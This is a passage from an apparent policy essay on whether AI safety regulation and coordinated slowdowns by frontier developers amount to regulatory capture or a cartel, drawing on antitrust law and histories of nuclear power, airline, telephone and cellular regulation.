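Other critics objected to who was writing the rules. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the columnist Timothy Carney (2026) thinks "capture" is the wrong word, because big business created these regulations and so has controlled them from the start. That is a good point about how influence works, but it matters little for Carpenter and Moss's test, which a law can fail from its first day if the industry turned it against the public. Writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want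 to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, has invested in Anthropic and says he is proud of it. But he called what Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing "very dangerous", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He feared "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" and objected in particular to people close to the two companies paying outside groups to campaign for stricter rules.

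These critics want different things. Lonsdale warns against regulation driven by fear, while Karpf wants the government to use its existing powers much more aggressively. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups also asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. The coalition, which included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and several AI safety organisations, saw the danger of capture as a reason to regulate AI more strictly.

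### The reply that only giants would be bound

Defenders of the proposals answer that frontier rules could not shut out small companies because they would apply only to the largest ones. An article in the law and security publication Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should exempt smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. Draft laws mostly follow this approach. A federal bill that circulated in June 2026 focused on developers of powerful frontier models and left out most businesses that only use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). California's SB 27 would limit research only at companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on it.

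A law that slows Anthropic and OpenAI but not a start-up with $500 million gives the start-up a chance to catch up. This is a strong reply to the charge of entry-barrier capture, because a law meant to protect incumbents would slow the start-up instead.

It doesn't answer Lonsdale's complaint, which is about influence over policy, and it leaves out the companies just behind the leaders. A developer in fourth place might spend well over $1 billion a year and hope to overtake the other three. A common limit on the rate of progress could keep all four in their present order for as long as it lasted, protecting the first company's lead even though the law treated them alike and burdened no small firm.

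### Why a joint slowdown resembles a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually by raising prices or producing less. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money, much as they would by raising prices. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by their effects on competition.

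Governments have treated agreements about technology as cartels before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases, the slowdown made the product more harmful. Supporters of pacing say that slowing AI development would make AI safer, but courts have been wary of safety arguments too. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competing on price, although the society claimed that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

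A slowdown and a cartel also both need a way to detect cheating. Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the main problem for colluding firms is finding out whether one of them is secretly cheating. Embedded evaluators and published logs of computing power would solve that problem for companies that had agreed to slow down, whether their aim was safety or profit.

Even with good monitoring, the companies would need a reason to keep their word. Suppose four developers share a yearly profit of 100 under an agreement. One that cheats takes the whole 100 for a year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If each company values next year's profit at a fraction δ (delta) of this year's, keeping the agreement is worth 25/(1 − δ), so it holds when:

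25/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, or δ ≥ 0.75

Most companies are patient enough for that. But the calculation assumes that the others can catch up after a year with a company that cheats. If a year of unrestricted self-improvement gave the cheating company a permanent lead, cheating would be worth 100/(1 − δ), which is four times as much as cooperating, however patient the company is. A voluntary agreement to slow down is therefore least reliable when an intelligence explosion is close. It would need penalties large enough to outweigh a permanent lead, or monitoring quick enough to stop a company from cheating before it gained one.

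### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani reports that they claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, mostly through the public statements of September 12, and that the agreement would reduce the value of subscriptions. They trace the coordination to the employees' statement in July.

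The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that private agreements among profit-seeking companies would make AI more dangerous, and that it "could kill us all".

Proving an agreement may be difficult. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to offer facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just show that competitors acted alike. Four executives who praise an essay on the same day have expressed a shared opinion but have not obviously promised one another anything. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic also look like separate decisions, since they came at different times and for different reasons. Plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found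 private messages in which one company made its slowdown conditional on another's.

The companies face less legal risk when they ask the government to slow everyone down. In the coal case, the union and the large mines had also lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a higher minimum wage at mines that supplied a federal agency. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that such lobbying did not break antitrust law, even if the aim was to destroy competitors. The companies may therefore campaign together for a law that limits research, although a private agreement to impose the same limit could cost them triple damages.

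### A narrow waiver

Amodei had foreseen the problem, writing that the government need not take part in safety talks between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

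People disagree about whether antitrust law prevents safety talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer another way to structure the talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. Altman's reply gives them some support, since he thought the work could begin under existing law. On the other side, an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security, and that employees of leading developers often give this as a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Both could be right if talks about stolen models are lawful but lawyers are too cautious to allow them. That would justify clearer guidance on security talks but not permission for companies to slow down together.

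Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would allow both. Banks's press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and lists supporters from Google to the Heritage Foundation. A House version introduced the same day, July 23, has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

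The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the "development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, as well as its release and use, if their exclusive purpose is to reduce certain risks. One of these is AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of other listed dangers, such as people losing the ability to control it. Competitors could therefore agree on their own research compute cap or waiting period.

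The companies would have to tell the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division about the risk and the planned restriction beforehand, but would not need approval. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of their conduct with another purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed this test or seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

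These conditions are fairly strict. To show a second purpose, a plaintiff could even quote Amodei's essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But two gaps in the U.S. Senate text raise concerns about capture. Its explicit warning that the exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, market-sharing or boycotts applies only to the exchange of information and assistance, not to agreements to slow down. The department would also have to keep the companies' notices secret, so customers and competitors might never learn what the companies had agreed to.

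For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another said that, after the engineers' case of 1978, agencies are arguably barred from weighing safety against harm to competition. A third wanted the government to regulate developers in advance, saying they had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

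The U.S. Chamber of Commerce experts who favoured guidance suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could reassure lawyers about sharing information, but it would not stop subscribers from suing, because it covers only the department's intentions. A law that required every developer to slow down would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a legal limit has not made a deal with its competitors. Antitrust law therefore gives companies a strong reason to lobby for regulation, whether they sincerely want to slow down together or want protection from their rivals.

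## Nuclear power under a promoting regulator and a restrictive one

Companies that ask for a regulator can't be sure how it will treat them twenty years later. The American nuclear industry began under an agency that Congress had told to promote it. By the 1980s it faced a different agency, wary courts and several hostile state governments. Utilities ordered 259 reactors in all and cancelled 124 of them, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. People who expect regulation to stall AI often cite this case first. The case supports the argument about capture only if regulation caused the decline and special interests had captured the regulator.

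### A regulator with a product to promote

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology, until then a government monopoly, to private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) went on making weapons, but now also had to encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) attributes the rush to develop nuclear power mostly to politicians' fear that the Soviet Union would get ahead. Utilities hesitated because they saw no quick profit, so the AEC did research for them in its own laboratories, subsidised some of their own research and waived its charges for nuclear fuel for seven years. AEC research made up about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017).

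The companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. In 1957 General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped insure reactors. The Price-Anderson Act then added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million that private insurers offered for each reactor.

The AEC's safety advisers had less success. In 1956 a group of utilities asked to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of Detroit. A panel of outside experts reported that nobody had enough information to be sure it could run there safely. The commissioners approved construction, three to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before operating the plant. They refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan.

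Orders rose sharply after 1963, when General Electric offered to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. By 1967 nuclear plants made up nearly half the generating capacity that utilities ordered. Manufacturers were soon designing reactors of 1,000 megawatts, although their operating experience was with plants of 200 megawatts or less.

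Even a regulator that promoted nuclear power could cause delays. One utility executive compared the AEC's permit process to the Spanish Inquisition. Between 1965 and 1970 the agency's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

### From Calvert Cliffs to Three Mile Island

In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The recent National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, but the AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental issues at a licensing hearing only if somebody raised them. The court held that this made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, declined to appeal and told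 the industry that the agency's job was "to perform as a referee serving the public interest".

The AEC was also losing public trust over safety. In tests on a small model of a reactor core, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the break that had caused the simulated accident. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. Congress abolished the AEC that year, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975.

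The Energy Information Administration's yearly figures give these totals:

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–64, early AEC | 22 | 0 | 20 |
| 1965–71, AEC during the boom | 116 | 0 | 64 |
| 1972–74, AEC after Calvert Cliffs | 108 | 16 | 45 |
| 1975–78, NRC before Three Mile Island | 13 | 37 | 46 |
| 1979–2003, NRC after Three Mile Island | 0 | 71 | 2 |

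Utilities placed 42% of all their reactor orders in the three years after the court ruling and Schlesinger's speech. They had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, when the NRC opened. Yet the NRC issued about 11 construction permits a year before 1979, compared with 9 a year during the boom. Most of the NRC's permits were for reactors that utilities had ordered earlier, and the numbers don't show how much the permits' conditions cost. But the collapse in orders didn't begin with a refusal to issue permits.

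In March 1979 a stuck valve and operator errors caused about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to melt. Very little radioactivity escaped. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then imposed new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans. Utilities had already cancelled 53 reactors before the accident, so it could not have started the decline, but it made the remaining projects much harder to finish.

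Plants had become much slower and more expensive to build by then. American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely needed 150 to 200, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*. Construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after the accident, though Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* reports that 38 reactors cost $3,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt and only ten cost more. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no electric utility would seriously consider a new nuclear plant.

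### Demand and interest rates

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists the reasons utilities gave for the first 100 reactor cancellations, often more than one for each reactor. Lower forecasts of electricity demand contributed to about half of the cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, and changing or uncertain regulation to 37. Eighteen reactors had lost their cost advantage over alternatives such as coal, and state authorities had refused to certify six.

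Until the oil embargo of 1973, regional forecasts put growth in peak demand at about 7% a year or more, enough to double it in ten years. By the early 1980s a typical forecast was around 3%, which would raise demand by only 34% over the same period, so a utility would need about a third of the extra capacity it had planned. By the end of September 1974, before the NRC existed, utilities had postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

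From 1972 to 1982 utilities cancelled almost five times as much nuclear capacity as coal, oil and gas capacity. Weak demand doesn't explain this difference. Nuclear plants took longer to build and needed more money up front, so they were the obvious projects to drop when borrowing became expensive.

Delay and interest rates also made each other worse. Suppose a utility spends the construction budget evenly over *T* years and pays interest at a rate *r*, which compounds until the plant opens. The total cost is then the budget multiplied by (e^(*rT*) − 1)/(*rT*). Interest adds the following percentages to the budget:

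| Interest rate | Built in 5 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 37% |
| 12% | 37% | 124% |

Seven years of delay add 23 percentage points at the lower rate and 87 at the higher one. Some of that interest only makes up for inflation, but a utility still had to find the money before it could sell any electricity. A regulator that caused the same delay in both cases would do almost four times as much financial harm at the higher rate, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from regulation.

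Regulators didn't cause all the delays. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, which covers 1963 to 1976, attributes longer lead times partly to utilities' decisions to postpone. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, attributes delays to shortages of materials and skilled workers as well as a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system.

### Rules that changed during construction

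The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A utility could get a construction permit with an unfinished design and unresolved safety questions, then needed a second licence to operate the plant. This let utilities start building early, but the regulator could still demand changes after they had poured the concrete.

A rule that requires more space between two safety cables costs little while the plant is still being designed. Once workers have installed the cables, they may have to tear them out, cut new openings and reroute pipes that are now in the way. Engineers must then redo their calculations and inspectors must check the new work, while other crews wait and the utility keeps paying interest on the money it borrowed to build the plant.

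Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, looked for this effect by comparing the cost of a standard Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987 across 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. The government's cost database lists several causes for the rise in indirect costs, including new safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, rework and low morale.

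Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures directly interfering with construction. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign, some of it for safety. The rest came from declining performance on site. In one survey, workers at six plants were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials, or because too many crews were working in the same place.

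The 30% is therefore an estimate of the most direct effect of safety regulation, and the full effect was probably larger. The estimate also covers only one building, whose direct costs were 3–4% of the plant's total. But it counts against the view that regulation explains nearly everything, and so does St. Lucie 2 in Florida. That reactor was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, yet the utility finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt.

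The two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, provide a later test. They had a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction begins, but their cost still rose from an initial estimate of $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and a similar project in South Carolina installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than assumed in industry guidelines.

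### The dispute over cost data

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) argued that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear technology. If they were, regulation would matter much less. Earlier studies had concentrated on the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. This paper covered 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all the reactors ever built. It used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay.

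They found that the United States was an outlier. Reason reports that, adjusted for inflation, costs in France, West Germany and Canada roughly doubled from their low point, while American costs rose more than sixfold. In South Korea, costs fell continuously. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus blamed Three Mile Island for the American increase, which he thought had mainly affected plants under construction at the time of the accident.

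In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected to nearly every step. Overnight cost leaves out interest, which is a large part of the total cost of a ten-year project. The French figures also left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other charges. Adding these and the full interest would raise the French total from €73 billion to €106 billion. South Korea was the only country with falling costs in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. Koomey and colleagues agreed that Three Mile Island had raised costs, but pointed out that 40% of American cancellations came before it.

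They are right that a utility deciding whether to build has to count the interest. But overnight cost helps show whether the plants themselves became more expensive, apart from delays and interest rates. The correction would add 45% to the French total. That would steepen the French trend if the missing costs fell mostly on later plants, but it is not enough by itself to turn a doubling into a sixfold increase. The American rise therefore still looks unusual, and national conditions must explain some of it.

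The timing is a problem for Nordhaus's explanation. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang 2017), a study of seven countries, dates the change from falling to rising costs to the late 1960s and the 1970s. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, the AEC reported in March 1968 that costs had risen 15–20% in a year. The regulator still promoted nuclear power then, and the Calvert Cliffs ruling was three years away. *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites government figures showing that reactors begun in 1966–67 cost twice their original estimates. Those begun in 1968–69 cost more than three times the original estimates for the 1966–67 reactors. Many of these reactors opened after 1971, so later rules may have caused part of the overrun.

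### France and South Korea

France built each reactor in its main series in 65 to 90 months, and costs rose only modestly within the series. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France, bought them all, and the safety regulator was an office inside the industry ministry. In South Korea, a single company designs, builds, owns and operates the plants. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the 2016 study, the country also avoided the expensive early stage by importing large foreign reactors first.

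In both countries, the state regulated nuclear power and was also committed to building it, much as the AEC had been. Fast construction under such regulators fits the view that industry influence speeds up a technology. But a single buyer that orders the same plant many times would save money under any regulator, because its engineers and crews can repeat their work. American utilities, by contrast, chose from several manufacturers and often had each plant customised.

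Closeness between builders and regulators may also hide problems. In 2013 South Korea shut down reactors after discovering that suppliers had forged test certificates for safety cables.

### Who had captured whom

The AEC of the 1950s and 1960s is a poor match for Carpenter and Moss's definition of corrosive capture, even though it overruled its safety experts and withheld bad results. The definition requires the industry to cause the distortion, but Congress had ordered the AEC to promote nuclear power, and politicians were often keener on it than the utilities were. The clearest evidence of industry pressure is General Electric's threat over insurance, which led to a subsidy rather than weaker safety rules. The AEC also sometimes imposed requirements that the industry opposed.

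After 1971 environmental groups, judges and state governments gained influence. New York refused to help plan for an emergency at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed never to operate it. These opponents resemble the lobbies that Dean Ball thinks will use an AI agency as a chokepoint. They count as captors only under a broad definition of capture, and many acted out of a sincere fear of accidents.

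Some critics thought the industry still controlled the NRC. As a presidential candidate in 2007, Barack Obama called it "captive of the industries that it regulates". An agency can be lenient towards existing plants and still make new ones very hard to build. That would be entry-barrier capture if the owners of existing plants had sought it, but they were largely the same utilities that had ordered more reactors. Those utilities lost about $10 billion on the first 100 cancellations, though they passed most of the loss on to customers and taxpayers.

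So the industry had the most influence when utilities were ordering reactors quickly, and the slowdown came after that influence weakened. The argument that captured regulation slows technology requires the opposite pattern. This history better fits the view that developers go fastest when regulators are on their side.

There are good objections to that reading too. Demand collapsed and interest rates rose in the same few years, so the industry might have shrunk under any regulator. Orders also stayed high for three years after Schlesinger told the industry to fight its own battles. Many of the reactors that took twelve years to build were ordered and received their permits under the AEC.

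The AEC's leniency may have helped cause the later restrictions. The agency let companies start building huge plants before anyone had properly tested their emergency cooling, and its secrecy destroyed much of the trust the industry needed. If so, corrosive capture sped nuclear power up for about a decade and then contributed to a longer slowdown. It's impossible to be sure from one boom and one collapse, because nobody can know what would have happened under a stricter AEC.

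### The reforms since 2024

Recent American policy has moved partly back towards promotion. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to change its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. He dismissed one of its commissioners the next month.

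Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. Nobody knows yet whether the reforms have made nuclear power cheaper, because a plant licensed under them would take years to build. Faster reviews would reduce interest costs, but they would do little about crews who spend much of the day waiting for materials.

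### Why AI is harder to stall

A nuclear plant is large and fixed in one place, and it earns nothing until a regulator lets it operate. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, can continue its research while it waits for a building permit or for approval to release a model.

Rule changes partway through a project, which made nuclear regulation so expensive, would also cost AI developers less. A training run takes months, so a change halfway through would waste less work than it would on a half-built reactor. A developer can often modify a finished model with further training instead of starting again. AI companies have faced no collapse in expected demand comparable to the one that hit utilities after 1973.

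Each new reactor needed its own site, crews and concrete, whereas a developer can copy a model onto any suitable chips within hours. The breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes, was the closest thing nuclear power had to a self-improvement loop. Even in optimistic designs, a breeder would need about ten years to produce enough spare fuel to start a second one, which would be no better than the first.

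## Airlines, telephones, medicines and data protection

Regulators of airlines, telephones, medicines and personal data had different powers from the nuclear regulators, and different relationships with the companies they supervised. People who argue that captured regulation would slow AI expect an industry to shape the rules, newcomers to disappear and the technology to stop improving, in that order. So for each case we need to know who shaped the rules, whether new companies kept entering the market, and whether the technology kept improving.

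### Forty years without a new trunk airline

Erickson (2026), in *Against AI regulatory capture*, uses the Civil Aeronautics Board as his first example of an industry taking over its regulator. He fears that the audits Amodei wants would be a fixed cost that large developers could easily absorb and start-ups could not.

The airlines had helped to create the Board, so they did not have to take it over. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, write that in the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 the industry "succeeded in establishing a system of protective economic regulation". Officials had their own reasons to agree, since they distrusted competition after years of depression and wanted strong airlines in case of war. The Act told the Board to promote aviation and gave it control over entry, fares, subsidies and mergers.

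Sixteen trunk airlines, which flew the main interstate routes, kept their existing routes automatically. Between 1950 and early 1978, 79 companies applied to join them, often offering lower fares, and the Board rejected them all (Ascik, 1978, *Airline Deregulation*). It admitted smaller local airlines, but these still carried less than 10% of domestic traffic in 1978. Mergers reduced the sixteen trunk airlines to eleven, although traffic had grown by around 15% a year. On 80 of the 100 busiest routes in 1958, one or two airlines carried at least 90% of the passengers.

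Congress ended control of entry and fares with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, and 47 new airlines had started by 1984. Only seven of the airlines that had started interstate service by 1984 were still flying in 1990. But the many applications before 1978 and the many new airlines afterwards leave little doubt that the Board had been keeping companies out.

### Fares before and after 1978

The Board had no authority over flights within a single state, so economists could compare the fares it regulated with those of airlines it didn't control. In 1965 the lowest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only inside California, charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco in the same kind of turboprop, and the trip was only 59 miles shorter. The Californian route was the busiest in the world, which made its planes easier to fill. But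 Borenstein and Rose also describe a 1972 study that estimated the airlines' costs and still found regulated fares 20% to nearly 100% above the competitive level.

The trend over time, however, shows no clear break at deregulation. After inflation, the average price of flying a mile fell by 2.1% a year in the decade before deregulation, 2.0% a year in the decade after it, and 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2011.

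To estimate what fares would have been under continued regulation, Borenstein and Rose used a formula that the Board had devised in the 1970s and the government still updates. Actual fares in 2011 were about 26% below the formula's, a saving worth some $31 billion to passengers that year. But the formula assumes that planes are 55% full, and by 2011 they were 83% full. Suppose 80% of an airline's costs stay the same however many people are on board. Spreading those costs over 51% more passengers lowers the formula's fare by:

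1 − (0.2 + 0.8/1.51) = 0.27

That 27% would cancel the whole saving. But the correction probably favors the Board too much. Under regulation, the share of seats filled had dropped below 50% by the early 1970s, while California's airlines had filled more than 71% in the early 1960s. Regulated airlines would have needed some new reason to start filling more of their seats.

The Californian comparison is therefore better evidence that the Board kept fares high. The steady fall in fares over time happened because aircraft kept getting cheaper to run.

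### Jets behind an entry barrier

Mowery's *Federal Funding of Research and Development in Transportation* reports that the cost of flying one seat one mile fell tenfold between 1933 and the arrival of the Boeing 747 around 1970. It also cites an estimate that productivity in air transport grew by 8% a year from 1948 to 1966, faster than in any other American industry. At that rate, productivity quadrupled over those 18 years, while the industry's regulator admitted no new trunk airline.

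National Airlines began the first domestic jet service on December 10, 1958, with leased Boeing 707s, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. American Airlines followed in January with jets of its own. The Board's rules encouraged the switch to jets. Airlines couldn't compete on price, but the law barred the Board from limiting their schedules, and most important routes had more than one airline. So they competed with more flights, better meals and newer planes. The Board also refused to let an airline with older, slower aircraft charge less than a rival with new ones, so an airline that still flew propeller planes couldn't keep its passengers with a discount and had to buy jets too. To get jets early, airlines paid manufacturers large sums in advance, which helped fund development.

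Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, doubts that regulation deserves much credit for the adoption of jets. Turbine engines cut costs and improved service, so any airline would have wanted them. Pacific Southwest flew its first turboprop less than eleven months after a trunk airline did, and its first Boeing 727 fifteen months after that model entered service. Jordan thinks regulation mainly produced aircraft that were slightly better but more expensive to run, such as the DC-7, Douglas's last piston-engined airliner.

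All this competition was expensive. Pacific Southwest produced about twice as much per employee as the trunk airlines in 1965. Jordan calculated that fuller planes and longer use of each aircraft would have saved the trunk airlines about $315 million a year on aircraft alone. When the Board raised fares to help them, they added flights until the extra money was gone. By 1978 their profit margins were only 3–4%, so forty years of protection from newcomers had not made them rich. Some of the gains went to their staff, whose wages were perhaps 10–15% higher because of regulation.

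The Board also controlled only the companies that bought aircraft. Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed designed the aircraft, competing with one another and drawing on a great deal of public money. Even in 1983 the federal government paid for nearly 74% of the aircraft industry's research and development, much of it military. We therefore can't learn from the airline case what would have happened if a captured regulator had decided who could build planes.

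It does show how companies behave when a regulator protects them from newcomers but not from one another. If a government licensed three AI developers and stopped them from undercutting each other, they might well compete by buying more chips and training better models.

### AT&T and Bell Labs

AT&T ran the Bell System, which provided most American telephone service, and also made its own equipment at Western Electric and did its own research at Bell Labs. From about 1907 its president, Theodore Vail, argued that one regulated telephone company would serve the public better than several competing ones. Congress put interstate service under the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934.

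Bell Labs was one of the most productive laboratories in history. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the silicon solar cell in 1954, and Claude Shannon published the founding paper of information theory while working there in 1948. AT&T could afford this research partly because its customers had no other provider, much as Schumpeter's defence of large firms would predict.

But AT&T was much less welcoming to other people's inventions. Its terms of service forbade customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texan, sold a device called the Carterfone that connected a two-way radio to a telephone call. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban the device when it did no harm to the network. Independent companies could then sell telephones, answering machines and modems, although for some years AT&T made customers rent a protective device to connect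 them.

An earlier antitrust case allows a better test of how the monopoly affected innovation. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the consent decree that settled the case in 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. The decree affected only the Bell patents, so the difference between the two groups estimates the decree's effect. A 2017 version of the study found that innovation building on Bell's patents rose by 17%, mostly because of young and small companies. The increase lasted but occurred only outside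 telecommunications.

The likely reason is that a start-up with free use of the patents for a telephone switch still had almost nobody to sell it to, since AT&T bought from its own factory. In other industries, newcomers could use the patents and find customers. So although the monopoly produced remarkable inventions, it held back innovation by outsiders in its own market. For AI, a similar order would make the leading developers share their methods, which would help smaller companies compete but also speed up their research.

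### The wait for cellular service

A typical mobile telephone system in the 1940s used one powerful transmitter for a whole city, so each call occupied a radio channel across the entire area. A cellular system divides the city into small zones, each with a weak transmitter, so that distant zones can use the same channel at the same time. Douglas Ring of Bell Labs described the idea in a memo in December 1947.

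AT&T had asked for the frequencies it needed to develop such a system, but the FCC refused. According to Sear, the FCC's limits allowed only 23 conversations at a time in each service area, which removed the commercial reason to do the research. According to American Heritage, the FCC did not want to give more frequencies to an expensive service that seemed to have few uses. At busy times, 40 customers might be waiting for a channel.

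Hazlett (2017), in *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, blames the FCC for nearly the whole delay. He points out that in 1945 the FCC's J.K. Jett told *Saturday Evening Post* readers that millions of people would soon be using "handie-talkies" and that getting a licence would not be difficult. In the version FEE republished, Hazlett adds that the government did not allocate the frequencies until 1982 and took another seven years to hand out all the licences.

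A company history from AT&T (2023) gives a different explanation. It credits Ring with the concept but says that the microprocessors and electronic switching it required were still decades away. The length of the delay depends on when a working system first became possible:

| Starting point | Years until the first American commercial network, in October 1983 |
|---|---|
| Jett's article, 1945 | 38 |
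| Ring's memo, 1947 | 36 |
| A practical system at Bell Labs, late 1960s | About 15 |
| Motorola's hand-held telephone, 1973 | 10 |
| Japan's first commercial network, 1979 | 4 |

Hazlett's estimate of a four-decade delay assumes that companies could have built in the 1940s what they built in the 1980s. That is hard to believe, because the system has to pass a call from one zone to the next without the driver noticing. A delay of 10 to 15 years is easier to defend. The delay could have been longer, because companies that expected to get the frequencies might have developed the missing technology sooner. The comparison with Japan gives the shortest delay, but Japan had a state telephone monopoly, so it doesn't show what an open market would have done.

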